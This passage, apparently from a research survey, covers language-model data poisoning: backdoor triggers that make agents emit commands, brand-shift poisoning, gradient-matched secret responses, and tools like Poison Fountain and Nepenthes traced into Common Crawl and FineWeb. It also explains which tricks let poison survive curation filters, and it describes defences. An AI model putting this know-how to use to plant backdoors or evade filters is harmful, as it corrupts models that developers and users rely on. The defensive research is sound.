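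This backdoor did not work reliably with a small number of poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the data, a comparable run produced it on 20.0%. Each figure comes from one training run, and a run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse than the one with 2,500, at 0.8%.

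Neither study from 2026 repeats the 250-document experiment on a larger model. The largest model Hu and colleagues trained is less than a third the size of the largest from 2025, and they say that confirming the trend at production scale would need more computation than they had. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando co-wrote all three backdoor studies, so the backdoor evidence also comes from overlapping teams.

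### Absolute counts and poison rates

If a developer collects ten times as much clean data, the attacker needs ten times as much poison when success depends on the poison rate, but the same amount when it depends on the absolute count of poisoned documents.

The number of poisoned documents is a natural measure for a backdoor with a rare trigger. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no examples of a different response to it. A claim about Citroen competes with all the other text about Citroen in the data, so one might expect the proportion of poisoned documents to matter more.

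For overall quality, a rate is the obvious measure because the poison competes with all the clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poison rate *ε*. In models of up to at least 774 million parameters, the relative increase followed an approximate power law:

> perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1 ≈ *C* · *ε*^*a*

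The constants *C* and *a* were fitted to the results and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies did because they wanted to measure general damage. A model with the gibberish backdoor might show almost no damage by this measure, because its answers to clean prompts stay normal.

The brand experiment varied the number of poisoned tokens as well as their share of the training data. At 0.001% poison, the shift before tuning grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. But the largest model had trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest, and so on twenty times as many poisoned tokens, about 520,000 compared with 26,000.

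Two models that received similar numbers of poisoned tokens shifted by similar amounts, although their poisoning rates differed tenfold. The 65-million-parameter model, poisoned at 0.01%, received about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model, poisoned at 0.001%, received about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1. The number of poisoned tokens therefore seems to matter for brand preferences too, at least before instruction tuning. It does not fully explain the shifts, since the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with about 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the largest model shifted by 11.2 with 520,000.

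### Why 250 comments may not be enough

Graf and colleagues estimated how many pages an attacker would need by combining the survival rate of one kind of text with the effect of another. The comments in their survival tests were readable questions and answers, while the 250 documents had contained long stretches of random tokens. Gibberish might pass the filters less often, and it is more likely to disappear if a developer has a language model rewrite the pages.

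The simulated comments were also much shorter than the documents with the gibberish backdoor. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the backdoor documents averaged 1,680 tokens. At those lengths, 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the amount in 250 backdoor documents. None of these studies tested whether such short texts could install the backdoor.

The brand experiment gives a better idea of the effort persuasion would take. Even at the lowest poison rate, the largest model's training data contained about 520,000 poisoned tokens, equivalent to some 10,000 comments. In the HalfLife estimate, about one posted comment in 25 survived extraction and curation, so the attacker would have to post roughly 260,000 comments instead of 6,300. This would produce a shift of 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 after.

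At the 0.1% rate, the attacker would need about a million surviving comments and would have to post 26 million, more than a third of the estimated 73 million pages that accept comments. These figures also assume that the developer trains on every surviving comment. A model of this size would normally use only a sample of the available web text, so the attacker would have to post even more.

The researchers mixed the poison into the training data without including the comment pages. They repeated the same 40 texts, and at the highest poisoning rate each text appeared more than 20,000 times in the largest model's data. A real campaign would produce more varied text surrounded by unrelated articles, and either difference could change the effect.

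### Teaching a response that the data does not contain

All the poison described so far contains the behaviour or claim it is meant to teach. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training data. They call this indirect data poisoning, in the other sense of the term. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset check whether someone had trained a model on it.

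The method uses gradients. The gradient for a piece of text lists how each parameter should change to make the model better at predicting that text. The dataset owner calculates the gradient for the secret prompt and response, then searches for a different text *x* with a similar gradient:

> choose *x* to maximize cos(gradient for the secret response, gradient for *x*)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. In that case, a training step on *x* changes the model much as a step on the secret would. The owner searches using a surrogate model and adds many copies of the resulting texts to the dataset.

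The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison. To test a model, they gave it the secret prompts and checked whether the tokens of the secret responses were among its most probable next tokens. A random token has a 20 in 49,136 chance, or about 0.04%, of being in the top 20. For four secrets with five-token responses, the probability that an unpoisoned 1.4-billion-parameter model would match the responses as well as the poisoned one did was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The owner could therefore detect the poisoning with near certainty, but the test doesn't measure how often the model would give the secret response.

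Using the method for an indirect attack would be difficult because the attacker has to know the developer's tokenizer and model architecture and have enough computing power to train a surrogate. The poison still worked when the surrogate and the target differed in size, and larger surrogates produced more effective poison for the smallest model. But the researchers did not test a different tokenizer, which would split the same text into different tokens. They also left post-training to future work.

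Preprocessing would be a further obstacle, because the optimized texts were mostly garbled strings of words and fragments, and an existing quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make these texts less conspicuous. Plain-language poison can pass as normal writing, and an attacker can write it without knowing the tokenizer. But it has to state the claim or include the trigger, so a developer who knows what to look for can search for it. Searching the training data for the secret used in *Winter Soldier* would find nothing.

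## Poison Fountain and crawler tarpits in real crawls

In those experiments, researchers put their poison directly into training sets they controlled. Outside such experiments, programmers have released tools that let website owners feed generated pages to AI companies' crawlers. The people who run these tools can see which crawlers visit, but not what happens to a page afterwards. Reddit users disagree about whether the tools' output gets past the filters on training data. Of 43 threads with testable claims about the output, users in 11 asserted that it does, and users in 16 expected the filters to remove it.

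Zhang and colleagues tested these claims in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, which also counted discussions of Nightshade. They followed the output of three tools, Nepenthes, Iocaine and Poison Fountain, into Common Crawl, through four public curation pipelines and into one released training set.

### Endless mazes and faulty manuals

Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, a term older than AI crawlers. *Endlessh* (2019) defines a tarpit as a network service that deliberately delays its replies to waste attackers' time. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, adds a maze of linked pages. A simple crawler downloads a page, then the pages it links to. Every Nepenthes page links only to more Nepenthes pages, which the program generates on request and sends very slowly.

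A Markov chain generates the text on these pages. This program picks each word according to which words followed the preceding ones in some sample text. If the sample contains "the population of Las Vegas" and "the population of the islands", the chain may continue "the population of" either way. Each short stretch reads normally, but the sentences make no sense. One page has the "Red Sox against the Dutch" lying "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas".

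Iocaine sits in front of a whole website and serves generated pages to suspected AI crawlers and the real pages to everyone else. According to its version 2.0.0 documentation, it only generates garbage and is not meant to slow crawlers down. The generated pages contain titles, strings of words and links, but no article text.

Zhang and colleagues ran Iocaine on their own machine and sent a crawler into it. On an ordinary site with similar pages, the crawler ran out of links after 395 requests. In Iocaine, the crawler still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when it reached the researchers' limit of 1,500 requests.

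Poison Fountain, released in December 2025, lets website owners pass crawlers' requests on to a central service, which replies with newly generated text or code. The text usually looks like technical documentation and the code like ordinary source code, but both contain deliberate errors. Every participating site uses the same service, so its developer can change the poison everywhere at once. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026.

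### What the operators want

Aaron B, the pseudonymous creator of the crawler maze Nepenthes, described two uses for it in 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. A website owner can use it defensively, to make a crawler unlikely to find the real pages, or offensively, to waste an AI company's computing power. Aaron B called the program partly art and an expression of rage at how the internet is changing, and warns users that the code is deliberately malicious.

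Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but 404 Media reports that some companies ignore these requests, and that Anthropic's crawler visited the repair site iFixit more than a million times in one day. According to Iocaine's more recent documentation, the program's purpose is to reduce the load from crawlers without inconveniencing ordinary visitors. A tarpit can do this even if none of its text reaches a training set.

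Futurism reports that Poison Fountain considers machine intelligence a threat to the human species and wants to sabotage AI models through their training data. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) adds that the project's founders want to draw attention to how vulnerable AI systems are. Both accounts draw on an earlier report in The Register, a technology news site, whose source said that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

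A commenter on the forum Hacker News, who claimed to run an AI company, said that traps like Nepenthes are easy to avoid. Aaron B disputed this, citing several million lines of server logs that included visits from Google. The logs show that crawlers entered the trap, but a company can still discard the pages after downloading them.

### Two thirds of the code is faulty

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three team members read each response in a sample of 322 and looked for four kinds of defect: nonexistent programming functions, real functions used wrongly, false factual claims, and broken logic.

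They found at least one defect in 109 of the 164 code documents (66.5%) and in 110 of the 158 text documents (69.6%). One program should have saved a value if there was one and recorded a blank if there wasn't, but did the reverse. A news story described a baseball game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. Another text referred to Python 3.20, which does not exist either.

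The researchers did not check genuine code in the same way. Genuine code also contains mistakes, so the audit does not show how much worse Poison Fountain's code is than the code developers already train models on.

The errors are hard to find automatically. Six language models received the same instructions as the human readers, and the best scored 0.57 for agreement with the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human readers scored 0.92 with one another. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, which might do better.

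### From eight endpoints to 564 documents

Operators of commercial crawlers do not publish what they fetch or store, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the tools' output in Common Crawl. They collected 173 candidate web addresses, mainly from Reddit posts and comments. Eight were endpoints, meaning public addresses that users had disclosed as serving generated content.

A website can appear in Common Crawl without its poison if the crawler copied only the site's ordinary pages, so the researchers downloaded every archived page from the eight endpoints and counted only those with generated content. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found such pages from three endpoints.

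| Endpoint | Times captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own service | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| Home-made tarpit on a blogger's website | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The home-made tarpit serves the same few pages at many addresses, including one page at 13 addresses, so deduplication would remove most of its captures. Deduplication would remove only 16 of the 525 captures from the other two endpoints.

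Each of the remaining five endpoints yielded nothing for a different reason. One blocked AI crawlers. Another assembled its pages in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl, which does not run scripts, stored them without the generated text. A third returned only "too many requests" errors to the crawler, and a fourth served ordinary blog pages. The fifth, a copy of Poison Fountain on someone else's site, had no record in Common Crawl.

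All three successful endpoints belonged to people who had built the tools, so the study has no confirmed case of an ordinary website owner getting a tool's output into the archive. But its count is incomplete because it covers only endpoints disclosed on Reddit. The researchers separately checked two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which no post had disclosed, and found another 4,353 distinct documents, nearly eight times as many as from the three endpoints together.

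Even so, the 704 captures made up only about one page in 18 million, if each of the six crawls was about as large as the December 2025 crawl, which had 2.16 billion pages.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find phrases typical of Poison Fountain's errors that they could search the web for, but failed. Every defect they had confirmed by hand occurred only once in the 2,000 responses, because the service generates a new document for each request. The phrases that recurred were real names and standard licence text, which also appear in unpoisoned documents. A search for invented names in code also failed because it wrongly flagged 61.5% of the names in a sample of real code.

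### Code that passes like real code

Zhang and colleagues ran the output through the published filters to see what would happen to it after capture. For code, they used the pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open programming model, which kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered GitHub files. The test used about a thousand poisoned documents and two thousand real ones, so chance could explain a difference that small.

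The StarCoder2 filters remove markup, near-copies, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits, but they do not check whether a program works. Of the audited documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. Checking for syntax errors or missing libraries would not have helped much either, because 99.7% of the poisoned code was syntactically valid and it referred to missing libraries less often than real code did (3.0% of the time, compared with 10.0%).

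StarCoder2, however, takes its training data from public code repositories, while Poison Fountain delivers its code through web pages. The 93.6% figure applies only if someone uploads the code to a repository. A tool exists to automate these uploads, but the researchers did not use it or measure how much poisoned code has reached repositories that way.

### Text survives some pipelines and not others

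For text, the researchers reproduced the pipelines of three public datasets (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline). They also ran ordinary web pages and genuine technical documentation through each pipeline.

| Type of text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
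| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb keeps Poison Fountain's text much less often than ordinary English web pages, while C4 keeps it slightly more often. Of the ordinary pages that passed the language filter, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. Poison Fountain seems to do better under both when compared with all ordinary pages, but most of those were not in English and failed the language filter.

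A single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, accounts for 97.2% of the removals. The filters did not remove the text for being false. The rule counts anything between two spaces as a word, so the setting "timeout = 30" has three words, only one of which contains a letter. Technical documentation has many such lines, and FineWeb kept only 0.3% of real manuals, compared with 1.6% of the Poison Fountain texts written as documentation. C4 lacks this rule and kept about half of each.

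DCLM-baseline's low figure does not show that it detects poison, because it kept only 1.2% of a sample of documents that FineWeb had already accepted. When the researchers applied its quality classifier without the earlier filters, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

The tarpits failed for other reasons. FineWeb's text extractor found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 Iocaine pages, leaving almost nothing to filter. Nepenthes pages passed the general rules on word length, symbols and common words because their text is assembled from real prose, but each pipeline removed most of them at a later step.

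The researchers had generated or collected all of this text themselves, so they repeated the test on pages that Common Crawl had stored. The results for Nepenthes were similar, at 3.0% for FineWeb, 6.1% for C4 and 5.9% for DCLM-baseline. All ten archived code documents from Poison Fountain passed the StarCoder2 filters. The researchers could not test any commercial developer's pipeline, and results for the public pipelines vary so widely that it is hard to guess how a commercial one would perform.

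### The same nonsense with and without full stops

The home-made tarpit was the exception. Its pages were also nonsense, but 69.1% of them passed FineWeb and 63.6% passed C4. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues built their own tarpit with the same page layout, filled it with Markov text based on Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, and then changed one feature of the layout or text at a time.

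| Version of the rebuilt tarpit | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 91.9% | 49.2% |
| No punctuation at the end of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| Common words such as "the" removed | 4.2% | 49.2% |
| 60 links per page instead of 5 | 91.9% | 28.6% |

Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of pages that FineWeb kept from 16.4% to 91.9%, though the text was equally meaningless. The extra links made no difference to FineWeb, whose extractor discards lists of links before filtering, but C4 keeps them in the text. C4 also rejected about half of the pages in the original layout because Darwin's discussion of sexual selection contained words that it bans. DCLM-baseline's classifier rejected every page in that layout.

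Only about 1% of Nepenthes pages passed a perplexity filter after the researchers stripped out the HTML code. But the same filter would favour Poison Fountain's text, which had a median perplexity of 31, lower than the 42 of real web text in FineWeb. None of the published pipelines in the study includes such a filter.

Poison that researchers had designed to change a model's behaviour passed the filters just as easily. Zhang and colleagues took three published attacks, on movie-review classifiers, code-completion models and chatbots, and compared each poisoned document with its clean original. The survival rates of poisoned and clean documents never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Sometimes the poisoned versions survived more often, because the added text made a very short document long enough to pass. The poisoned movie reviews used a rare word as their trigger, like "zarf"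 in the kettle reviews, and only the perplexity filter removed them more often than the clean reviews.

### One page among 443 million

A page that passes a reproduced pipeline may still be missing from a real training set, so the researchers also searched FineWeb itself. The released version they searched contains pages that Common Crawl collected up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. Of the three endpoints, Common Crawl had captured only the Nepenthes maze by then, with 53 pages in four crawls.

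The researchers searched FineWeb's data from two of these crawls. Common Crawl had captured 36 maze pages in those crawls, and one was among FineWeb's more than 443 million documents. Its timestamp matched the Common Crawl record to the second, so both copies came from the same download. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. Finding one page is close to the 1.1 expected from the 3.0% rate in the earlier test.

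Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the tools' output. Common Crawl's 564 documents are not comparable to the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, because those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas Nepenthes produces text with no message and Poison Fountain introduces a different error each time. The variation that makes Poison Fountain's documents hard to trace also means that a model would rarely be trained on the same error twice.

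A model might still pick up general habits, such as careless logic in code, from many different errors. Nobody has measured how much of this material that would take. If the effect is more like a general loss of quality than a backdoor, it should depend on the poison rate, which was close to zero for known tarpit pages in the two FineWeb crawls.

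## How defenders can limit indirect poisoning

The HalfLife formula multiplies three probabilities, so a defender who halves any one of them doubles the number of pages an attacker has to try. Website owners influence whether a page accepts planted text. Developers influence whether their software captures the text and whether curation keeps it. If poison still reaches the training set, developers can limit its effect by how they train the model.

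### Records, accounts and moderators

A provenance record lists an item's web address, time of collection, file hash and, ideally, author. Developers can use it to run checks such as comparing hashes and to delete everything from a source that later proves malicious, but the record does not keep poison out. Developers may not be able to find poison from its content alone. Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, so Zhang and colleagues had to identify its pages in Common Crawl through the crawl records.

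At 200 bytes each, records for the 9.7 billion web documents left in Dolma 3 after deduplication would need only about two terabytes of storage. Keeping each record attached to its text is harder, because deduplication merges copies from several sites and some developers rewrite pages before training.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using public disclosures of poisoning tools to identify sources to exclude, since this works no matter how normal the content looks. All three endpoints they had traced into Common Crawl appeared in Reddit posts. But this method would have missed the two undisclosed sites run by Iocaine's developer, which supplied most of the tool output they found. Blocking Poison Fountain's central service would also miss any of its text that website owners can serve from their own addresses.

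Graf and colleagues propose a broader rule that gives less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or flags them for closer checks. They did not test it. The rule would also penalize legitimate articles that have an open comment form.

Graf and colleagues recommend that website owners require accounts, limit how often a visitor can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive or unusual comments. A change to WordPress would have the largest effect, since 79% of the open comment forms in their sample were on WordPress pages. If all of those pages required an account, and the sample is typical, the estimated 73 million pages that accept comments without one would shrink to about 15 million. An attacker who needs 6,300 pages would still have enough, and could also register accounts.

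Website owners lose some honest comments when they use these measures, and much of the benefit goes to AI developers, although owners have their own reasons to fight spam. Moderation tools that look for repeated text are the easiest to evade, because an attacker can use a language model to write every comment differently.

### Treating comments separately

Most curation filters assess whole pages, so Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software should either remove visitors' comments or filter them separately. They did not test this proposal, but by their formula, an attacker would need about 126,000 comment pages instead of 6,300 if the extractor removed 95% of the comments it now captures.

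To remove comments, the software first has to recognize them. More than a quarter of the comment pages in the sample had a generic form, which is harder to identify than a known platform. Removing comments also discards useful text, especially from forums, where visitors' posts are the main content. An attacker who knows a developer removes comments can post on forums or publish whole pages.

Filtering comments separately would keep more text. The quality classifier would then score each comment alone instead of averaging it with the article, which should expose random characters but probably not a fluent lie. Under the existing filters, 5.5% of the planted comments passed after extraction, compared with 7.2% of the natural comments they replaced, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant.

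The third proposal, also untested, is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag any page where new visitor text has appeared. Most new comments are honest, so this would flag many harmless pages. The comparison also needs an earlier copy, which many crawled pages lack.

A stricter version would keep only text that appears in two crawls several months apart. Like the waiting period proposed for Wikipedia snapshots, this would give moderators time to delete bad comments. The developer would lose recent text, and an attacker could still get around the filter by posting early on unmoderated pages. By contrast, Dolma 3's deduplication keeps the newest of several near-copies.

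### Rewriting pages before training

Safe image scaling removes one kind of hidden poison without having to detect it. Rephrasing can do something similar for text. Some developers already have a language model rephrase web pages to improve their quality, and Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison. They inserted four kinds of poison, each into 257 to 310 documents that had passed the quality filters. They then split the text into passages of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

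The last column of the table shows how many times as much poison an attacker would have to plant to end up with the same amount in the training data.

| Planted text | What had to remain | Share of documents | Planting needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% | Over 80 times |
| Trigger followed by a repeated question | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% | 100 times |
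| Trigger with a harmful answer | Trigger | 6.7% | 15 times |
| Trigger with a harmful answer | Harmful answer | 70.0% | 1.4 times |
| False or biased claim | Claim | 65.3% | 1.5 times |

Rewriting therefore defends well against text that no ordinary writer would produce, but poorly against plain claims. It separates most harmful answers from their trigger, which should prevent the backdoor but leaves the harmful answers in the training data.

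The test did not include an attacker who adapted to the rewriting. A good paraphrase has to keep names, so a company's name would probably survive better than a rare string. In the experiments on computer-operating agents, a file path containing a company's name was also the more effective trigger.

A developer who already rewrites pages gets this protection without using extra compute. For anyone else it takes a lot of compute, because a language model has to generate about as much text as it cleans. The model may also add mistakes.

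### Checking whether the content is correct

Published filters mostly check a document's format. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers to verify facts, imported code libraries and how programs behave, though their results show that this is difficult.

Checking whether a program's libraries exist finds little wrong in Poison Fountain's code, and checking whether individual functions exist is not much better. Among Python programs that use the standard library, 3.4% of the poisoned ones and 3.8% of the real ones referred to something that the library does not contain.

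Detecting the more common defects requires understanding the program. In the manual audit, 57.9% of the code documents misused a real function and 56.7% contained broken logic. To find broken logic automatically, a developer has to run the code in an isolated environment and compare the result with what the program should do. Code from the web often comes without a test for this, and an attacker can write code that fails only on unusual inputs.

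Checking for false claims is no easier. The audit found them in 41.8% of the text documents. Six language models repeated the audit, and the worst scored 0.16 for agreement with the human readers, not far above chance.

When poisoned documents are rare, filtering can remove far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Suppose 1,000 of a billion documents are poisoned, and a checker catches 60% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Deleting everything it flags would remove 600 poisoned documents and about 100 million clean ones. Such checks make more sense for a small collection, such as fine-tuning examples, or for sources that a developer already suspects.

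### Removing outliers

Another approach, called data sanitization, ignores whether an item is correct and removes it if it looks unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe it as a score *s* for each item *x* with label *y*:

> keep (*x*, *y*) only if *s*(*x*, *y*) < *τ*

The defender sets the threshold *τ* for each class so that the rule removes a chosen share of its items. Some clean data is therefore lost even if there is no attack. Koh and colleagues tested five scores:

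- the distance from the average of the item's class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the averages of the two classes
- the loss of a model trained on all the data, which is high for items that the model fits badly
- the part of the item that lies outside the main directions of variation, much as in the PCA traffic detector
- the distance to the fifth-nearest item

These defences stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried. The researchers then designed attacks that took the defences into account. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on spam detection in Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

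Some of the scores change a lot when an attacker adds a few items close together. If six poisoned items are identical, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so all six appear perfectly normal on the last score. Clustering also lowers the loss score, because fitting a group reduces a model's total loss more than fitting one isolated item. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common linear classifiers, clustering need not weaken the attack. If the rules for keeping items are fixed and meet certain conditions, an attacker who can produce a model with *n* poisoned items can also produce it with at most *n* copies of two distinct items, one per class.

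Other scores, such as the distance from the class average, hardly change when the attacker adds 3% poison. Against defenses that use these scores, the attacker searches for the most harmful items that stay below the threshold. Solving this nested problem directly is slow, so one of the attacks first picks a decoy model that fits the training data well but makes many errors on test data. It then looks for permitted items that would lead training to that model. The decoy model has a low loss on these items, so filtering out high-loss items does not remove them.

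The attackers in these experiments knew the clean training data and put numbers directly into the training set. An indirect attacker would have to build raw items with the right features and get them past deduplication, which would remove identical copies. Getting past deduplication is possible when different raw items have the same features. For example, two emails with the same words in a different order have identical word counts.

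The error rates are for linear classifiers and provide little evidence about language models. But a filter that checks items one at a time can miss a coordinated attack on any kind of model. Stronger regularization, which limits how closely a model fits individual items, is an unreliable alternative. Koh and colleagues found that it can make a model more vulnerable, because the model is less able to fit the small poisoned group.

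### Many models and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), a defence that works without detecting the poison. DPA hashes each training item to assign it to one of many partitions, trains a separate model on each partition, and returns the answer that gets the most votes. A planted item enters only one partition, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose there are 251 models, of which 181 answer "spam" and 70 answer "not spam". In the worst case, every poisoned item lands in a different partition and switches a vote from "spam" to "not spam". After 55 such items, "spam" still wins by 126 votes to 125. The 56th could reverse the result. In general, leaving ties aside:

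> tolerated changes = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes one item and adds another, possibly in a different partition. So the guarantee in the example covers 55 added items but only 27 altered ones.

The guarantee holds for any kind of poison, even if the attacker knows the data, the hash and the training method. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers inputs with a trigger, as long as the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data.

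The hash that assigns items to partitions must depend only on the item itself. If the developer assigned items by their position in a list, one insertion could move all the later items to other partitions. Training must also give the same result every time, so Levine and Feizi sorted the items in each partition and fixed the random seeds.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on a small part of the data. The table shows results for MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 training pictures). The last column gives the number of changes to the training data at which at least half of the test images would still be classified correctly.

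| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Tolerated changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since most answers were wrong |

Using more partitions allows a larger margin between the winning class and the runner-up, but it also makes each model less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee against nine changes covers about 0.02% of the training data, while the image-scaling backdoors used 5%. The vote may withstand more poison than the guarantee covers, but defenders can't rely on that in advance.

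Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who change only labels. It tolerated 124 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions, and its accuracy was 90.3%. Every model also learns from all the unlabelled pictures, so this version assumes the developer can trust them, which isn't true when an indirect attacker supplies the pictures.

*Finite Aggregation*, a later method introduced in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), uses each item to train several models and arranges the overlaps to strengthen the guarantee. Bagging, another later method, trains the models on random samples and gives a guarantee that holds with a certain probability.

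DPA and Finite Aggregation may not have much room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs *n* clean examples to learn a prediction, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If this is true, both defences are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the model that learns from the fewest examples.

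### Counting pages instead of training items

These guarantees count items in the preprocessed training set, but an indirect attacker plants raw items. If a pipeline splits each web page into five passages and hashes each passage separately, one page can reach five partitions. A guarantee against 55 added items then covers only 11 pages. A planted page can also cause two changes to the training set, an addition and a deletion, if deduplication keeps it and removes a clean near-copy.

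A developer can avoid this by hashing the source instead of the item. If everything from one website goes into the same partition, an attacker who controls one website can change only one vote, and the guarantee in the example covers 55 websites.

Any step that normally uses the whole collection must then run separately within each partition. Otherwise, one planted page could influence every model through deduplication, feature selection or a tokenizer fitted to the data. Levine and Feizi corrected a small case of this problem. The image-training code they reused rescaled pixel values with constants computed from the entire training set, so they computed new constants for each partition.

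Hashing by website has drawbacks too. A few very large sites would make the partitions uneven, and deduplication would miss copies of the same text in different partitions. The method works better against an attacker who has to buy each source, such as an expired domain, than against one who can post comments on thousands of websites.

### Guarantees for language models

Voting is harder for language models because an answer consists of many tokens, and each token depends on the ones before it. If two models give the same answer in different words, their votes are counted separately. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore have all the models vote on each token before generating the next.

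They also distinguish two guarantees. Stability means the poison cannot change the output at all, and validity means it cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 13 of 21 models vote for the command "copy", 6 for "move" and 2 for "delete". An attacker can change the answer by switching four votes from "copy" to "move", but must switch six votes to make "delete" win. The guarantee against the more harmful command is therefore stronger.

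In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker used 50,000 examples of requests and the software tools an AI agent should use for them. They divided the examples into 500 partitions and fine-tuned a model with about 1 billion parameters on each. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The models' vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

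An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the models in parallel would remove the delay but would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made the answers about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

The guarantees for ordinary text cover only short passages. One test used 20 models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, trained on human preference data. Basic DPA guaranteed about the first six tokens of an answer against one changed example, but less than one token on average against nine. The validity guarantee, which rules out only a chosen harmful answer, covered 20 to 25 tokens against one changed example and 8 to 9 against nine.

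The vote did better against an actual attack. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack's highest success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% against the vote.

In both experiments, the guarantee covers only data added after pretraining. All 500 models in the tool experiment start from the same pretrained model, so a web page that poisoned this model could affect every vote. To extend the guarantee to pretraining, a developer would have to train many models from scratch, each on a small part of the available text.

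### Whether to hide the pipeline

Keeping the pipeline secret helps when the poison depends on its exact details, as it did for StingRay on Drebin and for image-scaling attacks. Plain comments do not depend on such details, and even feedback from the public filters did not significantly improve their survival.

Developers may not be able to keep their preprocessing pipeline secret. Many use the same few extraction and scaling tools, and an outsider can work out some image preprocessing settings by querying a finished model. Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should hold even against an attacker who knows the training procedure and the clean data, though a real attacker may know less.

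Publishing training data and filters lets outsiders find weaknesses. Graf and colleagues could measure how well comments survive filtering because Dolma 3's filters are public, and Zhang and colleagues could find a tarpit page in FineWeb because anyone can search that dataset. A company that keeps its data private has to look for such weaknesses itself. But open projects also reveal their sources and filters to attackers.

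A developer can release the filtering code but keep a few detection rules and the list of suspected sources private. It can also wait to publish the pipeline until it has collected the data. The delay prevents attackers from tailoring poison to that dataset, but not to the next one if the developer reuses the pipeline.

### Testing survival with harmless documents

A developer can measure how much planted text would survive without waiting for an attack. Graf and colleagues did this from the outside by replacing real comments in saved web pages with their own text and running the pages through public filters. A developer can do the same with the real pipeline:

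1. Make a private copy of the pipeline and of the raw data, separate from the system that builds the real training set.
2. Write harmless test documents, each with its own invented fact, such as the opening date of a kettle museum in a village that does not exist.
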